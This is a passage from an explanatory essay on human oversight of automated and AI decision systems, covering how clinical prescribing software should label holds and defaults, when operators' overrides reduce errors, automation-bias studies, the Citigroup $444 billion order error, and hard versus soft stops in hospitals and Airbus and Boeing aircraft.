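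A default also needs a label after it has taken effect. Otherwise, an order sent because nobody responded looks the same the next morning as one a colleague reviewed and signed. A label such as "Sent at 10:40 by timeout, no doctor reviewed it" would prevent the next doctor from deferring to the order as a colleague's decision. A quantity that was already filled in when the prescriber opened the form needs a label for the same reason.

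The effect of a reversal can also be unclear. If the doctor cancels the held twice-daily order, the earlier once-daily order may come back into force, or the patient may be left with no blood thinner. Yan found that stopping a coding agent often halted its next step but left the user unsure of the resulting state. One of Yan's proposals is for the interface to show which state a recovery restores. For the doctor, "Cancel" could become "Cancel and keep once daily".

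A shift handover changes who can release or reverse an order without changing the order itself. If the day doctor goes home at eight with an order still in the queue, a screen that names them as the person who can cancel it is accurate but doesn't help the staff on duty. One solution is to treat the order's owner as part of its state and require the night doctor to accept the order. Until they do, the screen keeps showing the day doctor as the owner, with a note that the handover is incomplete. Staff can then at least see that nobody on duty owns the order while there is still time to act.

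Whether a doctor can override the system can depend on the department. In intensive care, the system may only warn about a dose that it would block on the general ward, perhaps for good reason, since intensive care staff watch patients more closely. A doctor who covers both units would then get different results when ordering the same dose for the same patient. The screen should name the unit whose rules apply.

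Two people can also each believe that the other has the final say. The doctor types a reason and assumes the pharmacist will check the dose. The pharmacist sees the reason, takes it as a considered clinical decision and releases the order. As an invented example, suppose either of them would catch 80% of wrong doses if they believed they were the last check, but only 50% if they believed the other was. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, which is less than the 80% one person would catch knowing they were the only check. A simple precaution is to show the same sentence on both screens, such as "The pharmacist decides whether this dose is safe". The hospital has to agree on who decides first, because the software can't settle that.

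Updates are harder to notice because nothing about the patient changes. Say a hospital committee lowers the limit for refusal from a risk score of 70 to 60 on a Monday. An order for a patient who scores 65 would have drawn only a warning on Sunday but now needs a pharmacist. Yan observes that people treat an agent's past behaviour as a rule, although it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do next, and a doctor who has seen the same warning fifty times will probably do the same. A line on the first affected order ("New rule since Monday: this dose needs a pharmacist") would reach the doctor when they need it, unlike an email. The hospital also has to decide what happens to orders already in progress when the limit changes, and show that too.

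Users should get as much notice when a refusal is loosened to a warning as when a warning is tightened to a refusal. The stricter rule usually causes a delay, which someone may eventually notice. Under the looser rule, orders go through, so a doctor who had been relying on the pharmacist to catch mistakes loses that check with no delay to reveal the change.

### The FAA's rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has written rules on much of this for its own systems. *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) sets requirements for the agency's staff and contractors, and all of its departments may use them. They do not bind hospitals, banks or courts. *Automation* (FAA, 2003), a chapter from the 2003 edition, already called for designers to use as few modes as possible and to keep users informed of the current one. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*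 (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) proposed a new version of the chapter, with a section on preventing mode confusion. Together, the 2003 chapter and the 2021 proposal touch on all four questions.

| Question | Closest rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What state is the system in? | Indicate the current mode with highly noticeable design features. | Cardosi and colleagues |
| What happens if nobody acts? | Make clear whether the user or the computer should do a task at a given time. | FAA |
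| Who can release or reverse the decision? | Let the operator delegate a function and take it back. | Cardosi and colleagues |
| What has just changed? | Indicate each change of mode, and explain how it affects the work and the user's responsibilities. | Cardosi and colleagues |

The second row is the weakest match, because a rule about roles doesn't require a countdown or a description of the default. The 2021 proposal is firmer than the 2003 chapter about mode changes. The chapter says the status of a mode "should be clear", while the proposal says the system "shall" indicate the change, and standards normally reserve "shall" for requirements. The proposal also says that if the system overrides a user's selection of an unsafe mode, it must tell the user that it has rejected the command. By contrast, the original "Continue" button let the doctor believe that the software had accepted the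 order.

Another proposed rule would have the operator verify any mode change that could have significant consequences. This is sensible for someone who sits at a console all day, but it works less well when a blood test result tightens the gate on a prescriber's orders while the prescriber is asleep. The software could tighten the gate at once and ask the prescriber to acknowledge the change before their next order for that patient.

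The 2003 chapter also has a rule that automation should not be able to veto users' actions without leaving them a means of override, unless there is too little time for the user to decide. The doctor's hard stop breaks this rule on a strict reading, because the doctor cannot lift it, but complies on a looser one, because a pharmacist can. The proposed chapter omits the rule and instead calls for an override wherever a function is critical to the system's integrity or the user has to work outside normal tolerances. Whether a gate should ever refuse is a separate question, but it is hard to think of a good argument against showing that it has refused.

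### Experiments on switching control

Nearly all of this is reasoning and expert advice, but one study looked at people sharing control with an AI whose role could change. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had people play "hand-and-brain" chess with an AI. One partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the hand, chooses the move. At the start of each turn, the player chose whether to delegate or take guidance. To delegate, the player acted as the brain and let the AI choose the move. To take guidance, the player acted as the hand and chose how to move the piece the AI had named.

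The eight players came from a local chess club and ranged from novices to strong club players. Each played one full game alongside an AI of intermediate strength, while the researchers tracked their gaze and facial expressions. After leaving out opening moves and positions that one side had already won, Nargund and colleagues analysed 381 choices of role. The players switched roles in 133 of them (35%).

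Before a switch, players looked more widely over the board, and the positions were slightly more critical (0.052 against 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1). Moves after a switch were worse, losing the player's side an average of 0.43 of a pawn's value, compared with 0.33 when the player kept the same role. Switching may not have caused this, since players tended to switch in harder positions. Nargund and colleagues think that having to choose a role on every turn tired the players and made them less willing to switch.

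Before the game, seven of the eight players said they would rather be the brain when paired with a partner of similar strength, but only three players' choices in the game matched their stated preferences. This is a reason for caution about surveys of how much control people want, including the survey of Microsoft's developers.

Nargund and colleagues also trained a model to predict switches from gaze, expression and the state of the game, with a best accuracy of 65%. Players kept the same role in about 65% of the choices in that dataset, so always predicting "no switch" would have been right about as often. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored the model second by second, not turn by turn. They suggest that software could use such signals to offer a change of control at a good moment. Offering a change seems harmless, but software that made the switch itself would add the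 kind of uncommanded transition that surprised Degani on the exit ramp, and the user could not see what triggered it.

The sample is very small, with eight people playing one game each, and the statistical tests pool their turns as if each turn were independent. A more basic limit for understanding mode confusion is that the players chose the mode themselves on every turn, so they always had the chance to know which one they were in. The study examines when people want to hand over control and can't show whether they notice when control changes without their input. It does suggest that a system should display who holds control rather than ask the user to choose before every decision.

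Direct experiments on mode confusion in office or clinical AI are hard to find. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) comes fairly close. Clinicians tried several ways of sharing control with an AI while steering a robotic system through a laboratory model of blood vessels. They responded very differently to two modes that both split control between clinician and AI, and how useful they found a mode seemed to depend on whether they could understand and predict what the AI did. This fits the argument for showing the next transition, but clinicians' opinions of a mode don't show whether they knew which mode was active. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people in a classroom experiment managed stock under three arrangements, ranging from full authority over each order to guiding an AI that placed the orders. Each arrangement lasted a whole game, so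 the experiment could not test whether people would notice a change of control partway through.

Yan's incidents are more directly relevant to the problem, although they did not come from an experiment. None of the 30 reports described a user noticing a problem before the agent began to act, and in 16 the user noticed only after the damage was done. Selection explains some of this, because a person who spots the problem in time has little reason to file a report.

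This would not be difficult to test directly. Doctors would work through a series of simulated orders, and partway through, the gate would switch from warning about orders to refusing them, without an announcement. After each click, the researchers would ask where the order was now. Half of the doctors would use the original "Continue" button and half the repaired screens, and the difference in wrong answers would show how much the repair helps. The researchers should repeat the test some weeks later, because a doctor who reads a new label carefully on the first day may well click past it without reading by the hundredth order.

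## Do people override when the system is wrong, and only then?

A clear screen lets a doctor see that an order is on hold and that they can release it, but they still have to judge whether the system is right about this patient. Human review reduces errors only if doctors override more wrong outputs than correct ones.

### When overriding reduces errors

Take a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake cost the same. The system errs at rate *e*. The operator overrides a share *h* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct outputs. As there are only two answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. The errors left at the end are the ones the operator missed plus the ones the operator introduced:

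joint error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than the system's own error rate only if *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if more than half of all overrides are right. The table gives three cases in which the operator catches half of the system's errors (*h* = 0.5).

| System's error rate (*e*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Errors removed per 1,000 decisions | Errors added per 1,000 decisions | Joint error rate |
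|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 50 | 72 | 12.2% |
| 10% | 3% | 50 | 27 | 7.7% |
| 2% | 3% | 10 | 29 | 3.9% |

The operator behaves identically in the last two rows, but cuts errors by nearly a quarter with the weaker system and almost doubles them with the better one. The better system makes fewer errors for the operator to catch and produces more correct outputs that the operator can wrongly override. An operator who catches half of all errors reduces total errors only if they override less than 5.6% of correct outputs when the system errs 10% of the time, or less than about 1% when it errs 2% of the time. Operators therefore need to be more selective when overriding a better system. In practice, *h* and *f* may also change as a system improves. Operators may override it less, which helps, but the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot.

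The overall override rate, which hospitals often track for drug alerts, combines how often operators override wrong outputs (*h*) with how often they override correct ones (*f*). If operators override 5% of outputs, they might be correcting half of a weak system's errors or rejecting correct answers from a strong one.

*Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment* reports results from a real task, choosing the scanning protocol for 800 CT scans. A language model alone made the best choice in 738 of them. Radiologists who saw its suggestions made the best choice in 741, only three more. They correctly overruled the model 36 times and wrongly overruled it 18 times, which suggests a larger gain, but the 18 probably leaves out cases where they replaced the best protocol with the second best. Radiologists in training gained more, making 750 best choices with the model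 and 729 without it.

When a system is more accurate than the person using it, the pair often does worse than the system alone. The In-Mind article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports this pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. It suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it. They also underestimate the system even after seeing its accuracy figures, and dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a colleague. All three tendencies would raise *f*.

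### When one mistake costs more than the other

In child protection, leaving a child in danger is usually far worse than making an unnecessary visit. Suppose it is *k* times as bad, and let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong, given everything the operator knows about the case. Overriding advice against a visit is worthwhile when *p* > 1/(1 + *k*), while overriding advice to visit is worthwhile only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* = 9, these thresholds are 10% and 90%, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify a visit, but the operator needs to be nearly certain before cancelling one.

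This can reverse the conclusion from the first row of the table, where the operator removes 50 errors and adds 72. If all 50 were missed dangers and all 72 are needless visits, the operator has prevented harm equivalent to 450 needless visits and caused 72. If all 50 were needless visits and all 72 are missed dangers, the operator has prevented 50 needless visits and caused harm equivalent to 648. The joint error rate is 12.2% in both cases.

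Designers may already have set the system to lean towards advising visits. Many of those visits will then turn out to be unnecessary, but that alone is not a reason to override the advice.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, so it lowers *h*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, which shows that experience reduces the bias without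 removing it. These figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and the error rate was high.

A general warning to be more sceptical gives the operator no way to tell good outputs from bad ones, so it may raise *f* along with *h*. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections using a made-up AI that was 86% accurate, medical students were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. The least experienced physicians came next. They probably lacked the skill to tell which advice was correct, since too much trust in the AI should have made them good at taking correct advice.

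### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a good system deteriorates. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, then made it less reliable in each successive block of ten sounds. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and the visual display of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

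Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answers. The accuracy of their first answers, given without the AI's help, did not change significantly across the four blocks.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
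| 4 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, the participants' overrides made a good system's answers less accurate. Their error rate of about 19% means that they rejected nearly 10% of its correct answers if they caught none of its errors, and about 21% if they caught them all. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, so the participants' accuracy equals *h*, the share of the AI's errors that they overrode. That share was 58%, while random guessing would have got half of the sounds right.

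Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants did not meet the first standard in block 1 or the second in the other three blocks.

Few of the 48 participants realised the AI was failing. Afterwards, 6 (12.5%) mentioned a decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported one when the researchers asked directly. Most participants had therefore disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that it had become unreliable. They apparently received no feedback on their answers, and people doing real diagnostic work often get none on the same day either.

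In the last block of one study, the group that answered before seeing the AI's suggestion got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the suggestion first. The answer-first group's initial answers were as good as in earlier blocks, but its members gave up some of the correct ones after seeing the AI disagree. Schlicker and colleagues had expected answering first to help. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can adopt a machine's answer.

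A loss of self-confidence may explain this. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy had not fallen. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. When the two disagreed, participants could tell only that one of them was wrong, and they had an accuracy figure for the AI but none for themselves.

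Each group had 24 people, so the study is better evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm. The last block also combined two faults, so it can't show how people respond to an AI that is always wrong but otherwise looks normal. A hospital is unlikely to see a system's accuracy fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be even harder to notice.

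### What call workers in Allegheny County could see

More encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses county records on the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory". The worker then needed a supervisor's approval to decline it, but didn't need approval to investigate a report with a lower score.

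The fault made some of the tool's inputs read as zero, so some families received the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, compared with 57% of those marked as mandatory by mistake. They made a much sharper distinction when the score was too low. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

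Later events suggest that the workers were right about these families. Of the families they investigated in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were more willing to add an investigation than to drop one, which makes sense because wrongly dropping one can do more harm. They may also have found it easier to spot a history that the tool had missed than to justify dismissing a high score. But they still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* doesn't show that people catch most errors. Its percentages also can't be used directly as *h* and *f*, because a correctly calculated score can still be high for a family that doesn't need investigating, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly off.

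The main difference from the heart-sound study is probably the information people had. The call workers had listened to the call, which the tool had not used. They could also open the county's records, where the values the tool had misread as zero were still correct. A worker could find three earlier reports on a family there and see that a low score made no sense. The participants in the heart-sound study had the recording, its visual display, and the patient's age group and sex. To check the AI, they had to do the whole task again and decide whose answer to believe.

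De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also think that showing the values behind each score might have helped workers notice the fault, though it might equally have discouraged them from opening the records. The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was broken. A good override therefore protects one family, but to find the fault, somebody has to look for a pattern across many overrides.

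A randomised trial in Colorado supports the idea that it matters whether people have information the system lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 children whose families had been reported to child protection. For a random group of families, teams of social workers could see a score based mainly on the family's history. The score did not use the new allegation, which the teams read in full. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in that group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or simply pick those with the highest scores. Their notes more often mentioned changes over time and who had custody, which suggests that the score prompted them to read the new report in light of the family's past.

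Grimon and Mills also simulated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better than the teams who could use it, though the main measure of harm only just reached statistical significance. The trial had no faulty scores, so it shows that people can add something to a working system but doesn't test whether they can catch a broken one. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving the algorithm less information than the workers had may have helped, because the workers knew exactly what it had left out.

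### Explanations

An explanation could in principle give the operator something to check, as the county's records did. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers showed about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants a handful of cases with help from AI models, some of which were biased. When the models were biased, explanations made no statistically significant difference to the clinicians' accuracy, which was 61.7% without an explanation and 63.9% with one, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

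The effort of checking may account for this. *AI Watchdog (2026)* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If an AI highlights part of a scan, the doctor still has to read the scan. But if prescribing software shows "kidney test: two days old" beside its suggested dose, the doctor can quickly see that the result is out of date. The most useful explanation for someone deciding whether to override may therefore be a plain statement of which data the system used, without its reasoning.

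Fluent explanations can strengthen overreliance. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, describes an experiment in which conversational explanations did this and also increased people's trust. In another experiment, explanations helped groups avoid following wrong advice but didn't help them accept correct advice, so the explanations raised *h* without lowering *f*. The groups also took longer, and people deciding alone benefited less.

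Showing people the evidence seems more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* cites a question-answering study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the responses listed their sources. It also describes a proposal for systems to set out the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. People would then have no recommendation to anchor on, but busy staff would lose the shortcut that makes many of these systems attractive to them.

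Another approach is to warn the operator about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

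Participants in the heart-sound study had only a general accuracy figure, which didn't help them decide which answers to doubt and became false as the AI's accuracy declined. A case-by-case rating can direct the doctor's attention to likely errors. But the trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped, and its overall score doesn't separate how often doctors caught errors from how often they rejected correct advice. The traffic light would also stay green for any mistake the other models share.

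### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But it had disappointing results in the heart-sound study, and three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If the technique works mainly for people who would have thought hard anyway, it will do little for the operators who need it most.

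Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing clinicians the AI's view before they gave their own with showing it afterwards. They had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which also summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's view first did significantly better, by about 9 percentage points.

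The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so a clinician who relied on it would usually have done better. Because the system was so capable, the trial provides little evidence on whether deciding first helps people catch errors. After clinicians in the group that decided first saw the AI's output, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinion was not independent of the clinician's. Clinicians who decided first gave the system their own answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be separate, included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation when the system had partly repeated their own view.

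A simple fix is to withhold the clinician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own. The clinician's answer then can't influence the AI's, but the clinician still needs a way to settle any disagreement. For the patient on the blood thinner, the doctor could choose a twice-daily dose before seeing the software's once-daily suggestion, and then waver, like the participants who gave up correct answers about heart sounds. Seeing the date of the kidney test would give the doctor a reason to keep the twice-daily dose.

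## When should a gate refuse to be overridden?

The date of the kidney test helps the doctor only if the software lets them act on it. Soft and hard stops can both fail. A bank in London had a gate that was too easy to override, and two hospitals in Philadelphia tried one that was arguably too strict.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The details below come from the *Final Notices* (2024) of the two regulators that investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks.

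The trader was selling a basket, a bundle of stocks that follows an index. The order form had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader then checked the size in a field that normally multiplies the units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. That looked like the expected number, and the trader went ahead, although other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

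A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard stops and the rest from soft stops. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down. One soft stop set a limit of $100 million on the value of the whole basket, but its message was at the bottom of the list and gave no value because the market data were missing. A final confirmation box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

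| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard stops | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the final confirmation | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale in small portions over the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by further controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
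| Sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

At 09:07, eleven minutes after the pop-up, the trader saw a strange figure on a separate risk screen. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and it stopped at 09:10. Meanwhile, an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000 for four years of weak trading controls.

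The hard stops worked, but they checked each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares. Under the $2 billion limit alone, a basket of 349 stocks could be worth almost $698 billion without triggering a hard stop. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each. In London, Citigroup had no hard stop on a basket's total value, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concludes that such a stop would have prevented the incident.

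Citigroup's limit in New York was $4 billion, about 69 times what the London trader meant to sell. The mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. A hard stop can therefore leave room for ordinary trades and still catch an error like this one. Citigroup added the same limit in London eleven days later and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

A better pop-up, such as one with the total at the top, might also have helped. But the final confirmation showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one, and the trader still clicked through. By then, the trader had already checked the size once and believed it was right.

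### A hard stop on two drugs

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues ran in two Philadelphia hospitals. Patients who take warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, into two groups.

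When clinicians in the first group ordered one of these drugs for a patient already on the other, they saw a message that the computer could not process the order. They could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering the one accepted reason, that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a certain kind of pneumonia. The researchers call this a "nearly" hard stop because of that second route, which clinicians used only seven times. Clinicians in the control group saw no message, but a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as was already hospital policy.

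The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, and on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the same alert would have appeared in the control group. The hard stop worked best in the first three months, though the groups still differed at the end.

The hard stop also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no record of an infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board thought the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the hard stop would work that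 it did not want to withhold it from the control group.

The success rate probably includes some of the harm, because it also counts clinicians who gave up on a drug the patient needed and so did not reorder it within ten minutes. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the hard stop prevented, so Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Roughly, if the effect was spread evenly over the 52 patients whose orders set off the alert, the hard stop spared about 23 of them a repeat order and delayed treatment for four. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how often the two drugs together cause a serious bleed, and how often a few missed days of treatment lead to a clot or an infection.

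Pharmacists and clinicians could talk by phone in both groups, but the hard stop shifted responsibility for calling from the pharmacist to the clinician. If nobody called under the old policy, the order presumably stood, whereas under the hard stop the patient didn't get the drug. The alert's wording may have made this worse. Its only mention of the pharmacy was for urgent orders of the antibiotic, and its instruction for clinicians who wanted warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first. Two of the four delays were in warfarin treatment. A clinician whose patient needed both drugs could easily have concluded that the alert couldn't be overridden.

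Strom said afterwards that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. Strom's example of a good use was blocking an order of isotretinoin for a pregnant woman, because the drug can cause birth defects.

### Airbus and Boeing flight limits

Aircraft makers face the same choice with less time to correct a mistake. An airliner can stall or suffer structural damage if it exceeds certain limits of speed, angle and load. On modern aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so software can enforce those limits.

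Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) describes the hard limits that the company has built into its airliners since the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the software will still prevent a stall and keep the load below 2.5 g, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes the 777's soft limits, which deter the pilot but do not prohibit anything. If the pilot banks too steeply, for example, the control wheel becomes much heavier, but the pilot can overcome this by pushing harder.

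Airbus's approach mainly protects against pilots who ask too much of the aircraft, perhaps in a panic. Boeing's lets pilots override the system when its designers have overlooked something or a sensor is wrong. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the US pilots' union, gives an example of what can happen when pilots can't do this. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway and slid over the water. Its software allowed reverse thrust and other braking aids only when it detected enough weight on both main wheels. It didn't, and the pilots, who knew they had landed, had no way to override it. They could not use the braking aids in time, and the aircraft ran out of runway.

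The union also wanted pilots to be able to exceed 2.5 g. Regulations require the structure to withstand about 3.8 g, and a pilot about to hit the ground might reasonably prefer a damaged aircraft to a crash. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. Recovering took more than 5 g and tore off parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco. John Lauber, who led Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) that an Airbus would not have got into that dive, because its software would have given up altitude to keep its speed. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

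A committee of the pilots' union compared hard limits, which pilots cannot override, with soft limits, which they can, by flying an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 through simulated escapes from high ground. The Boeing's soft limits had no distinct advantage. Pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus, where they could pull back fully without fear of a stall. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits, in case something unforeseen happened. The result is more convincing because it went against the team's preference, but a planned test cannot include situations that nobody has thought of.

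Accident rates don't show whether limits that pilots can't override are safer. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners, which have flight envelope protection. But it includes the Boeing 777 and 787 in that generation, and their pilots can override the protection. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude that neither approach is inherently better and that consistency and clear communication matter more.

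A less obvious drawback of hard limits is that people learn to rely on them. Airbus aircraft can lose some or all of their protections after multiple failures, and pulling the stick fully back may then no longer be safe. Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2018) point out in *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* that the stick gives no force feedback, so it doesn't help the pilot notice when a limit is acting.

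### When a hard stop does less harm

Suppose a gate has stopped an action, and let *q* be the chance that the action was right. Under a soft stop, assume that the operator always pushes a right action through, and pushes a wrong one through with probability *m*, causing harm *H*. Under a hard stop, assume that a wrong action never goes through, but a right one has to wait for release, at a cost *C*. On average, the hard stop does less harm when

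(1 − *q*)*mH* > *qC*

Four conditions therefore favour a hard stop:

- Legitimate exceptions are rare, which makes *q* small.
- The harm is large and irreversible, which makes *H* large. If somebody can cancel the action an hour later, *H* is little more than the cost of cancelling.
- The system can check the rule from data it really has. Missing or outdated data make the gate stop more right actions, which raises *q*.
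- A second person can release the block quickly, which keeps *C* small.

The value of *m* matters too. A hard stop adds little if operators already take a warning seriously, so it may be worth improving the warning first.

It is easy to underestimate *q* because it is a share of the actions the gate stops, not of all actions. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drug orders are wrong, and an AI flags 90% of the wrong orders and 5% of the right ones. It then stops 18 wrong orders and 49 right ones, so *q* is 73%. If doctors would push half of those wrong orders past a warning, a hard stop is worthwhile only if a wrong order does more than about five times as much harm as delaying a right one. A gate that depends on a risk score will often have a high *q*, but a simple cap on order size rarely will, because almost nobody has a good reason to exceed it.

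| Condition | Citigroup: $4 billion limit on a basket | Philadelphia: warfarin with the antibiotic | Airbus: 2.5 g limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions are rare | Yes | No, some patients needed the drug at once | Yes, airline pilots rarely exceed even 1.25 g |
| Harm is large and irreversible | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| The system has the data | Usually, but the price feed was down | It could see both drugs but not how urgent they were | Usually, but sensors can fail |
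| Someone can release the block quickly | Probably | On paper, but treatment waited up to three days | No, there are only seconds |

Citigroup is the clearest case for a hard stop. A trader with a genuine $5 billion basket loses a little time while somebody checks it, and the price may move against them, but an accidental sale is much worse. A hard stop based on the basket's total value would need a rule for missing prices, because the soft stop that used the same figure could not calculate it that morning. A rule that let the basket through would not have prevented the accidental sale. Holding every basket while the price feed is down would delay some ordinary trades, but that is probably acceptable if a colleague can look up the price.

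The Philadelphia hard stop met the conditions less well. The software could detect the combination reliably, but it could not determine whether the patient needed it, and so whether the order was justified or a mistake. That judgment depended on the phone call to the pharmacist.

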